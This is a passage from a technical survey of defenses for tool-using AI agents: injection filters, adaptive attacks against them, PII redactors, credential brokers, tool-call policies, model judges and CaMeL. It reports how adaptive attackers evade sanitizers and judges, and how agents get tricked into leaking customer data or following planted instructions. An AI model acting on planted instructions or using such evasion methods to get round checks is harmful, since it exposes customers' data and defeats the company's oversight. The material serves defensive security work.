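InjecAgent does not measure utility. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security evaluations and use their corrected version of AgentDojo instead.

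### Attacks adapted to the filter

The benchmarks also use fixed attacks, written before the sanitizer existed. A real attacker can reword an attack that fails. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore ran a three-stage test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only where the previous attack had failed. The first stage used a standard attack, and the second disguised the instruction as harmless text. In the third, a language model that knew which defense it faced revised the attack up to ten times, using feedback from the defense.

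They compared the sanitizer with PromptArmor, a filter that asks a language model to identify suspected injections and then deletes the matching text. The published success rate of attacks against PromptArmor on AgentDojo was 0.47%. After all three stages, attacks had succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor and 30% against the sanitizer.

| Defense | Standard attack | Added by disguise | Added by adaptation | Total |
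|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The researchers write that attacks had non-trivial success against the sanitizer only in the adaptive stage, but 12.5 of the 30 points in their figures came from the stage before. They think the sanitizer did better than PromptArmor because it writes a new version of the response, while PromptArmor has to find the exact text to delete. The comparison deserves some caution because they designed the sanitizer and could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results.

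Some of the failures show how a filter can help an attacker. In one, the sanitizer removed an obvious injection but passed on a second, which it misclassified as an authenticated request from the user. In another, it detected an unusually encoded instruction in a hotel review and translated it into plain English instead of deleting it. The agent then made the hotel booking the attacker wanted.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters against an attacker that rewrites its text after each failure. The attacker made the text less conspicuous if the filter had caught it and more forceful if the model had ignored it. The tests used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 13 sets of tasks, mostly answering questions and summarizing documents. The table gives averages. PIGuard is a classifier, and the other three filters remove suspected injections from the text.

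| Filter | Task score without attack | Success of standard attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |

PISanitizer's low score on standard attacks was the best in the table but a poor guide to its strength, since its result was among the worst once the attacker could adapt. The sanitizer from Bhagwatkar and colleagues was not among the filters tested, so its 30% was not independently checked here.

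These attackers could see how the defense reacted to every attempt, which an outsider normally cannot. But the filters that Geng and colleagues tested are open source, so an attacker who knows or guesses which one a company uses can practice against a private copy.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are harder to fool with the old attacks. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested five newer models without any added defense, and each resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a third benchmark. With these models, a filter could lower the attack success rate by about seven points at most, so reaching 0% would be much less impressive than it was with GPT-4o.

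Other attacks still work on recent models. Geng and colleagues had models answer questions using documents that contained planted instructions, such as to add a phishing link or falsely report a system failure. With no filter, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% against GPT-5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. These models were writing answers and had no tools to misuse, which may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than on AgentDojo. But a support agent that includes a phishing link in its reply does harm without making an unusual tool call.

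*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests a setup closer to a product in use, Gemini 3.6 Flash behind the defenses that Google's cloud platform adds. A standard attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and an adaptive attack limited to 25 queries to the defended model succeeded in 6. The numbers are small, and the test does not separate the effect of the platform's filters from the model's own resistance. The results suggest that a current model with filters can resist most attacks from an opponent limited to a modest number of queries, though 6 in 80 would be a lot for a support desk that handles thousands of tickets.

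Filters also have trouble with tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads. Geng and colleagues tested three filters with GPT-4o on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the next step often depends on information from third parties. Without a filter, the agent completed 56% of tasks and 40% of attacks succeeded. PromptArmor cut task completion to 6% and attack success to 1%. DataFilter cut them to 25% and 3%, and PISanitizer to 43% and 7%. A filter could cause the same problem for the support agent by removing an instruction it needs, such as a note on the courier's tracking page to confirm the delivery address before requesting a new delivery.

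### When the filter is also a language model

A sanitizer has to read the text it is supposed to keep away from the agent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes a system for authorizing tool calls, raises this objection to using a second model as a judge and cites earlier work in which planted text manipulated such judges.

A second model still helps because the sanitizer can only return text, so an attacker who fools it must also fool the agent to get an email sent. If the two models failed independently, both would fail on about 0.27% of attacks, which is the sanitizer's 0.47% miss rate multiplied by the 57.69% of attacks that the undefended agent obeys.

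Independence is doubtful, however, especially if both models are GPT-4o, because an adaptive attacker searches for wording that fools both. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, so that an attacker has to evade all of them. It cites two earlier studies of adaptive attacks. Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%, and Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve defenses.

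The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* avoids this problem by using fixed rules instead of a model. The rules remove text that imitates a message from the user or the system, text that addresses the agent about its task, and text that dictates a tool call. They are fast and predictable, but they cover only the forms that the programmers anticipated. One rule removes text inside the template that a benchmark uses for its injections, which should help on that benchmark but do little against an attacker who writes differently. The rules can also remove too much. When a clause addresses the agent, the filter deletes everything from there to the end of the tool response, so if a customer's message opened with "please check my order", the order number that followed might be deleted.

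Code filters work much better when the text they need to catch is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to extract secrets that researchers had given to a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In 15,000 attacks, no secret got past a check in the application's code that inspected each answer before the user received it. But that check looked for known secrets, whereas a planted instruction can be worded in any way.

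Some attacks contain no instructions. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents so that the model would give a wrong answer. This worked in 81% of cases without a filter, 82% with PromptArmor and 67% with PISanitizer, the best of the text-removing filters. On the support desk, a stranger could write that the customer has moved and give a new email address. *SPILLWAY* has a rule that removes one such claim, that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account. The rule would also remove a true notice, because nothing in the text shows whether it is true. The company would have to confirm the change with the customer, using contact details it already had.

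## How is sensitive data removed before a tool call?

An inline redactor inspects each tool call after the model requests it, and removes or replaces sensitive values before the harness runs it. If a filter on incoming text misses a stranger's false claim that a customer has moved, the redactor can still limit what the agent sends to the new address. It also helps when the agent shares too much without any attack.

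### One call through a redactor

Suppose the company adds a tool called `open_case`, which reports a missing parcel to the courier and returns the courier's answer. The agent requests this call:

```json
{
  "tool": "open_case",
  "arguments": {
    "parcel": "PX48213",
    "deliver_to": "Anna Keller, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds",
    "notes": "Parcel is late. Customer is anna.keller@example.com, paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111."
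  }
}
```

The courier needs the delivery address but has no use for the card number. A redactor could work through the call like this:

1. It parses the JSON and checks the text in every argument, including nested ones. If it cannot parse the call, it should fail closed, which means blocking the call instead of letting it through unchecked.
2. Its detectors find a name, a postal address, an email address and a card number, and record the type and position of each.
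3. It looks up what this tool may send to this destination. The company's rules let `open_case` send the courier a name and a delivery address, and nothing else about the customer.
4. It replaces the email address with the placeholder `<EMAIL_1>` and the card number with a note that something is missing. In a private table, it records which address `<EMAIL_1>` stands for.
5. The harness sends the altered call.
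6. The courier's answer reads "Case 7731 opened for `<EMAIL_1>`". The rules allow the agent to know the customer's email address, so the redactor restores it before the answer enters the agent's context.

The courier receives this version:

```json
{
  "tool": "open_case",
  "arguments": {
    "parcel": "PX48213",
    "deliver_to": "Anna Keller, 14 Mill Lane, Leeds",
    "notes": "Parcel is late. Customer is <EMAIL_1>, paid with card <REMOVED>."
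  }
}
```

In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) presents a redactor for agents that pay for web services through the x402 protocol. Each payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, any of which can contain personal data. The redactor scans all three, replaces any personal data it finds with a label such as `<PERSON>`, and blocks the payment if the filter crashes. Stantchev argues that a wrongly blocked payment is only delayed, while nobody can take back a name once the payment company has it.

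### What each detector misses

The simplest detector is a pattern that describes the shape of a value, such as the @ and the domain in an email address. In Stantchev's test on 2,000 synthetic payment requests, patterns found every email address, card number, US Social Security number and international bank account number, with no false alarms. The test was fairly easy, because the values came from a small pool in formats that Stantchev chose. Even so, the patterns missed about a fifth of the phone numbers, mainly those written without separators, and every personal name.

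A pattern for card numbers also matches other long numbers, such as a 16-digit order number. A checksum rules most of these out. The Luhn formula, which card numbers satisfy, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. About one in ten random numbers also passes. Pipelock, an open-source tool that filters agents' network traffic, combines Luhn with three other checksums for bank details and cryptocurrency keys, according to Help Net Security's *Pipelock*.

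Checksums can also cause misses, because a card number with one mistyped digit fails the test and may still be sensitive. The detector that Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, built at Cisco therefore flags anything that the text presents as a card number, and leaves the checksum to a later step. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

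Names need a different method, a named-entity model, which learns from labeled text to recognize people and places by the words around them. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction toolkit, combines patterns with such a model. In Stantchev's test, this combination raised recall on names from zero to 55.1%. The model recognized full names in ordinary sentences but mostly missed names in web addresses such as `/records/john-smith/summary`, where they have no capital letters or surrounding sentence. This is a serious gap for a tool like `http_get`, whose main argument is a web address. The checks were fast, with 99% finishing within 5.73 milliseconds.

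Lowering Presidio's confidence threshold probably won't recover the missing names. Stantchev's overall score barely changed between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) offers a likely reason. It found that the named-entity component in a multilingual version of Presidio gives every detection the same score of 0.85.

A company can also search outgoing calls for exact copies of values it already knows, such as its own API keys (passwords that programs use) or the customer record that the agent has just read. For a long random key, this produces almost no false alarms. A search for known secrets stopped them from leaving in 15,000 attacks. But exact matching fails if the agent writes "Keller, A." instead of "Anna Keller", and short values can cause false alarms, such as when a search for a customer named May matches the month.

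A language model can find information that has no fixed form, such as a description that identifies someone without naming them. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that GPT-4o detected 94.9% of the personal data in synthetic medical questions. Language models can also use context to avoid false alarms. On math tutoring text, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a precision of only 25.4% for Presidio, which flagged mathematical notation as identifiers. Several language models matched its recall with far fewer false alarms. This approach adds a model call to every tool call, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the redactor sends the sensitive data to a third party before it is redacted.

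### Precision and recall in tests

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It labels names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports very high scores on a standard benchmark, but Uppala measured much lower scores in independent tests. Presidio's scores vary even more across tests, and some of its lowest are on *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several public datasets.

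| Detector | Text | What counts as a match | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Agents' payment requests | Any overlap, same type | 97.2% | 83.4% | Stantchev |
| Presidio | Mixed datasets | Exact boundaries and type | 15.2% | 12.7% | *PIIBench* |
| Privacy Filter | Multilingual benchmark | Each token separately | 94.0% | 98.0% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Customer support, English | Exact boundaries | 46.2% | 84.1% | Uppala |
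| Privacy Filter | Financial documents, English | Exact boundaries | 63.8% | 49.0% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Medical questions | Exact boundaries | 32.4% | 81.8% | Uppala |

Part of the spread comes from the scoring. Under an exact-boundary rule, a detector that redacts "Ms Anna Keller" fails if the answer key lists "Anna Keller", even though it has protected her name. Answer keys also differ on what counts as sensitive. When Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel one popular benchmark, the model dropped between 59% and 86% of the labels in five categories, often because nothing in the text supported them. For example, one sentence includes an instruction to bring "your YV9022888", which the original key labels as a passport number. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of sampled disagreements, so some of the old labels may have been right.

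The customer support results are the most relevant to the support agent. Uppala reports them for each type of data as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Privacy Filter scored 0.975 on email addresses and 0.920 on phone numbers, but only 0.394 on names and 0.304 on postal addresses. Presidio showed a similar weakness in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), where it found every email address, but its precision and recall on locations were between 52% and 62%.

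Results for languages other than English conflict. Uppala reports F1 scores below 0.04 for Persian and Ukrainian, while OpenAI reports about 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian. Uppala's test required the filter to find every personal name in general text, and many of those names presumably belong to public figures, whom OpenAI designed the filter to ignore. OpenAI's test used sentences that its own models had written. Neither test is a good substitute for testing the filter on a sample of the company's real tickets.

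Such a sample could also train a better detector. Uppala found that an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, beat Privacy Filter after training on 100 labeled support messages in French, German or Spanish, while Privacy Filter had no extra training. However, XLM-RoBERTa had an easier task because it only had to find personal data, not name its type.

Newer detectors have improved on Privacy Filter in tests run by their own developers. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its detector had recall of 72.2% on legal text and 68.1% on medical text, compared with 64.0% to 67.1% for Privacy Filter. Before comparing recall, Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold to keep false alarms low on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, which is closer to how a company would use a detector. Their model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their labels and 9 of 14 under the original labels, with about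 a tenth as many parameters as the largest rival.

Surrounding words also strongly affect detection. In OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter, overall recall was 86.3% when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came before the value, 70.5% when the clue came after it, and 58.4% when there was no clue. For phone numbers without a clue, recall was only 31.8%. Tool arguments often contain bare values, so a redactor that checks each value by itself ignores useful context. Passing the argument's name to the detector along with the value might help, though OpenAI tested sentences, not tool calls.

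### Why 98% recall is not enough

A detector with recall $r$ on each item, whose errors are independent, catches all $n$ items with probability

$$P(\text{all caught}) = r^n$$

If a detector has 98% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 sensitive items in a document is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. It would miss at least one item in almost two thirds of such documents. To have a 95% chance of catching all 50, it would need a recall of about 99.9% per item.

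OpenAI's 98.0% figure is for tokens, not whole items, so it cannot go straight into this formula. A phone number contains several tokens, and catching most of them may still leave enough digits to identify someone. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a detector misses "john-smith" in one web address, it will probably miss it in the next fifty. Because misses bunch together, a perfect result is more likely than the formula predicts, but one weakness can expose the same customer in every call.

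A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Adding one that catches 90% of what the first misses would reduce the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% and raise the chance of catching all 50 items to about 90%. Two detectors that rely on surrounding words will probably miss many of the same values when those values appear without context, so it is better to pair a model with pattern or exact matching. Each extra detector also adds false alarms.

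### What should replace the value?

The replacement determines how much work the agent and its tools can still do. The table uses the card number from the `open_case` call.

| Method | Result | What still works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No card number | Tasks that never needed it | A tool may reject the missing value |
| Masking | `**** 1111` | A person can confirm which card it was | Two cards can share the same last digits |
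| Consistent placeholder | `<CARD_1>` everywhere | The agent can match records, and the redactor can restore the value | A tool that expects digits may reject it |
| Format-preserving replacement | A fake 16-digit number | Format checks pass | A tool may treat the fake as real |

Each sensitive value needs its own consistent placeholder so that an agent can tell the values apart. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter gives an example in which Maya Chen writes to Jordan about a product launch. Masking replaces both names with the same label, so an agent reading the result could not tell the sender from the recipient. The example also masks the launch date as a private date, although the date identifies nobody, so an agent could not add the launch to a calendar.

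A realistic fake keeps more tools working but needs the most care, because a made-up email address may belong to a real person and a courier might drive to a made-up street address. Presidio's replacement component can insert hashes or numbered labels but does not produce consistent, realistic fakes, as *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) notes. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from the original value. If the redactor does not mix a secret into the calculation, an attacker can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

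Restoring redacted values requires a table of the originals, and anyone who can read that table can undo the redaction. The redactor should keep it in a separate process that the agent cannot access. An agent that can run shell commands could read the table if it were stored in a file in its working folder. Deleting the table when the task ends limits what a later break-in could expose.

In some designs, the model sees only placeholders, and the redactor fills in the real values when a tool call goes out. The redactor should restore a value only for a tool and recipient that the company has approved for that type of data. Otherwise, an attacker can plant an instruction to email `<EMAIL_1>` to a stranger, and if the agent follows it, the redactor will fill in the real address.

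### Encoded values, streams and leftover copies

A sensitive value can leave in a form that the detectors do not recognize. For example, base64, a common encoding, turns a card number into letters and digits that look random. Pipelock decodes base64, hexadecimal and URL encoding before it searches for credentials. ClawGuard, an agent defense by Zhao and colleagues, is more cautious and asks the user to review any tool call that appears to contain encoded text. This also flags harmless calls, since programs routinely encode images and attachments.

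Unusual formatting alone can make a detector miss sensitive data. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall was 63.1% on values with odd spacing and 67.4% on numbers spelled out as words. Stantchev's redactor found URL-encoded email addresses, but the test did not include base64 or values split into pieces. An agent that can write code can invent an encoding or split a number across two calls, so no list of decoders can cover every case.

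Streaming creates a similar problem even when no one is trying to hide data. Many services return text in small pieces so that users can start reading at once. If one piece ends in "4111 1111" and the next begins with "1111 1111", a redactor that checks them separately may find no card number. The redactor has to hold back the end of each piece until it has checked it with the text that follows. Waiting longer gives a model-based redactor more context but delays the text. Tool-call arguments are easier to handle because the harness can wait for the complete call before running it.

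Redacting a call on its way out can also leave copies of the original elsewhere. The harness may have logged the full call before the redactor changed it, and error reports may contain it too. Stantchev's audit log avoids one such copy by storing the redacted web address. A code example in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) blocks certain requests from an agent but logs their full web addresses, so a customer's name in a blocked address would be kept off the internet but still stored in the log.

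The model's context usually contains another copy of the sensitive data, because it includes everything `get_customer` returned about Anna Keller. Redacting a later tool call does not remove that copy or the one already sent to the model's provider.

ClawGuard redacts tool-call arguments before they leave and tool responses before they enter the model's context. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user includes an API key in a request for a script. ClawGuard replaces the key with a labeled placeholder before the text reaches the model, the model writes the script around the placeholder, and the user inserts the real key on their own machine. If a key has already reached the model, the company can cancel it and issue another, but it can't do the same for a customer's home address.

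### Data for one purpose

A minimizer selects which data to send outside the company based on the purpose of the tool call as well as the type of data. A perfect detector would label "14 Mill Lane" as an address in every call, even in calls that don't need it. A courier needs the correct address to deliver a parcel, but a tracking page needs only the parcel number, and an email to the customer needs neither.

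In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to agents that share a user's personal information with outsiders. They drew on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information. For example, a doctor's office may need a patient's medical history, but a restaurant taking a booking does not. They worried that an outsider might invent special circumstances to make a request seem appropriate.

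AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, a minimizer, reads the user's task and personal data and selects only the data the task requires. The second receives that selection and talks to the outside party, such as a doctor's office. Because the minimizer finishes before the conversation starts and never reads the outside party's messages, those messages cannot make it release more. If the outside party later asks for something the minimizer left out, the agent can ask the user for permission.

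The tests used synthetic profiles and tasks such as booking a table or preparing for a medical appointment. Privacy is the share of inappropriate questions where the agent withheld the data, and utility is the share of appropriate questions it answered correctly. The table shows results for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from that period, on the easier of two question sets.

| Agent | Privacy, ordinary questions | Privacy, manipulative questions | Utility, ordinary questions |
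|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |

The protection lowered utility by about ten points, mostly because the minimizer sometimes withheld data that the task required. Gemini Ultra probably did better because it had also produced the labels for what was appropriate. With GPT-4, privacy under manipulation was still 86.8%, compared with 31.4% without a minimizer.

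The design depends heavily on a clear task. When the researchers gave the minimizer only a broad area, such as recommendations, instead of a specific request, average privacy on ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The support agent could have the same problem, because "Answer ticket 5120" gives the minimizer almost no information about the task, and the details are in a ticket that a stranger may have written. The employee could choose a category such as "late delivery" before the agent starts, so that the minimizer has a purpose from a trusted source.

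The minimizer from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which lowered benign utility by 13 points, runs on every tool call instead of once at the start, so it can apply different limits to the courier and the tracking page. But it reads arguments that the agent wrote after seeing untrusted text, which gives an attacker a way to influence it that AirGapAgent blocks.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent often needs a credential only to prove to another service that it has permission. The agent doesn't have to read the credential to do this, so the company can keep it out of the agent's environment. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends this approach, which it calls secret injection. A component called a credential broker holds the credential and adds it to requests.

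Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers a broker for agents that work in its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which their code runs. Small programs called outbound Workers intercept requests as they leave. Fetching code from a private repository works like this:

1. The agent sends a request to the repository without a credential.
2. The outbound Worker intercepts it and identifies the sandbox it came from.
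3. The Worker looks up the key for that sandbox, adds it to the request and forwards it.
4. The repository's response goes back to the agent. The key stays outside the sandbox.

A broker keeps the key out of the agent's files and context, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot find it there. With Pipelock, the agent holds the secrets and can reach the network only through a proxy that has no secrets, so Pipelock has to recognize a credential in whatever form the agent sends it. A broker avoids this detection problem as long as the receiving service does not repeat the key in its response.

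*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. A security check had found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file, and another agent's credentials were in a file that any program on the machine could read. In the new design, a separate container next to each agent holds the credentials, adds them to approved requests and limits how many requests the agent can make.

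The exposed keys are good evidence of the problem, but Maiti's 90-day deployment does not show how well the broker works. Although the abstract presents the broker as part of the deployed system, the paper's account of the 90 days lists it as a target for a later migration. During that period, the machines still kept credentials in files with tighter permissions.

The same approach can protect some customer data. The agent could give `open_case` only Anna Keller's order number, and the tool could fetch her address from the company's database. The model then wouldn't need the address to arrange a delivery. It would still need to read her message to understand the complaint, so a redactor remains useful for free text.

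A broker stops an agent from revealing a key but not from using it. If the agent follows a planted instruction to delete a repository, the broker will add a valid credential to the request unless a rule forbids it. One of Cloudflare's example rules allows only requests that read data, which would block the deletion but also any legitimate change to the code.

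## What decides whether a tool call may run?

A credential broker adds a valid key to any request that no rule forbids, so something else must decide which requests to forbid. For tool calls, that decision happens at an enforcement point between the model and the tool. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes this as a split between proposing and authorizing, in which the model proposes an action and the software hosting the agent decides whether to carry it out.

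The enforcement point can base its decision on the user, the agent, the task, the tool, the arguments and the origin of the data in those arguments. It can allow the call, deny it, ask a person, or change the call and run the new version, as a redactor does. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that can also let a call run with a warning, or suggest a safer version of a risky command.

In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software company Coralogix, warns against confusing what an agent knows with what it may do. The support agent needs Anna Keller's phone number to answer some questions, but knowing the number doesn't give it permission to send it to anyone else.

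### A policy for one tool

A short policy for the support agent's `send_email` tool could look like this, with the checks running from top to bottom:

```
when the agent requests send_email(to, body):
    ticket   = the ticket the employee opened     (from the ticket system)
    customer = the customer on that ticket        (from the database)

    if the employee may not answer this ticket:         DENY
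    if to is not the customer's address on file:        DENY
    if body contains another customer's data:           DENY
    if body contains a card number:                     CHANGE: remove it, go on
    if body links to a site not on the approved list:   ASK the employee
    otherwise:                                          ALLOW

if any check fails to run:                              DENY
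```

On an ordinary ticket, the agent requests an email to `anna.keller@example.com` with the text "Parcel PX48213 should arrive on Thursday." The call passes every check and runs. On the poisoned ticket, the agent requests an email to `parcels@example.net` with Anna's full record in the body. The second check denies this call because the recipient is not the address on file. The policy works without detecting the planted sentence, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

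An attack that stays within the policy would still succeed. For example, a planted sentence could make the agent tell Anna to phone a fake helpline. The email would go to the right address and contain no link, so the policy would allow it.

### Fixed rules

The `send_email` policy is a set of fixed rules, written in advance and applied by ordinary code. Fixed rules are fast and always give the same decision for the same call. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested such rules on 14 tool calls from an agent on a developer's computer. The rules gave the intended decision on 13 calls and took 0.2 milliseconds on average.

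The mistake came from a rule against deleting everything on the disk. The rule compared only the start of the file path, so it also matched a command to delete one temporary folder. AgentWall denied that command outright when it should have asked the user whether to approve it. This did no harm, but someone has to find and fix each rule like this. The support agent's rules would need similar upkeep, for instance when the courier moves its tracking page to a new site.

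Aegis, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) present in *AEGIS*, is a more general checker that works with 14 agent frameworks. It handles each call in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If anything lies deeper, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as destructive database commands and the paths of password files.
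3. It applies the company's own policies and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The agent stays paused while the person decides, with a limit of five minutes.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the seconds a model usually takes to respond.

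The perfect block rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the 48 attacks from known techniques. Even with a random sample of that size, a true miss rate of about 6% could plausibly have produced no misses. All six false blocks were legitimate database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. An agent that runs many such queries would often be wrongly blocked, while the support agent might never be.

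The built-in patterns also suit the support agent poorly. A legitimate email to Anna and a stolen copy of her record can contain the same name and phone number, and no general pattern can specify who should receive them. The company would have to add a rule for that in the third stage.

Test scores for fixed rules also depend on when the rules were last changed. AgentTrust has 170 rules and passes unclear calls to a model. It gave the right verdict on 95.0% of 300 scenarios and 96.7% of another 630, but Yang patched the rules before measuring the second figure and does not claim that the 630 scenarios were unseen.

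### Rules written for each task

Before the first tool call, ClawGuard gives the model only the user's request and has it list the websites, files and commands the task should and should not involve, so nobody has to write rules by hand for every kind of task. The user can edit the list before it takes effect. A few fixed rules always take priority, including bans on reading stored credentials and on changing the agent's own settings.

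ClawGuard then checks every tool call against both sets of rules. It denies a call if any part of it is on a forbidden list, and allows it if every part is on a permitted list. It asks the user about any other call, and blocks the call if the user doesn't answer in time.

The model writes the rules before the agent reads anything from outside, so a poisoned ticket cannot influence them. But the model also cannot use the ticket's legitimate contents. The request "Answer ticket 5120" does not name a courier or a customer, so the rules would probably be too broad or send many calls to the employee.

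Recent models already resisted most attacks hidden in web pages and files, so Zhao and colleagues learned more from attacks hidden in tools. Two of their test sets use tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. The table shows the average share of attacks prevented across five models.

| Test set | Location of the attack | Scenarios | No defense | ClawGuard |
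|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 84 | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of MCP tools | 438 | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools and their responses | 280 | 75.86% | 94.21% |

The researchers describe six SkillInject attacks that could still get past ClawGuard, although none did when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. These attacks changed the content of the agent's work, for example by making it give high scores to websites about green energy. They required no unusual tool calls, so ClawGuard had nothing to block.

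The ClawGuard paper does not report a rate of false blocks per call, but it does measure how much harmless work the agent could still do. The agent kept 87.4% of its usual task completion rate when every approval request was refused, and 95.1% when up to three approvals were allowed per task. Every request was also refused in the attack tests, so 87.4% is the completion figure to compare with those results. A user who approves requests would recover some of the lost work but could also approve an attack. ClawGuard increased token use by 5% on average, and the paper does not report how much delay it added.

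The quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them. When requests were refused, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its task completion rate and the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* independently tested ClawGuard with two small, older models. ClawGuard reduced the attack success rate from 16–33% to 4.29–7.00%, well short of the near-perfect results that Zhao and colleagues reported for similar attacks on newer models.

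### A model as judge

Some calls are hard to cover with any list. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project might mean only the copies on their own machine, or also those shared with colleagues. A second model can read the request and judge whether the call fits it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge of this kind. Calls that only read files and edits inside the project folder skip the judge. For most other calls, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool responses or the agent's explanations. Removing the responses keeps planted instructions away from the judge, and removing the explanations prevents the agent from influencing it toward a bad decision. Without this information, however, the judge often can't determine where a tool call's argument came from. If the agent tries to delete job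 "abc123", for example, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

The judge works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs toward blocking, and the model reasons at more length only about the calls that this check flags.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data theft missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
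| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless calls and overeager actions came from real work at Anthropic, while the data theft examples were synthetic. The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

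Outside testers have also measured model judges under attack. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using 72 planted-instruction scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the judge on, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so the judge had very few successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer.

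### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

A judge can be wrong about any call. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025, instead limits what untrusted text can affect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes its design. One model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

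For the support agent, the plan might be:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(5120)
customer = get_customer(ticket.customer_id)
parcel   = reader("Find the parcel number", ticket.text)
page     = http_get(COURIER_SITE + parcel)
status   = reader("When will the parcel arrive?", page)
send_email(customer.email, "Your parcel is due: " + status)
```

Here `reader` is the second model, and `customer_id` comes from the ticket system. The planted sentence in `ticket.text` reaches only the reader, which can only return a value for `parcel`. The sentence might make that value wrong, but it cannot add another `send_email` call.

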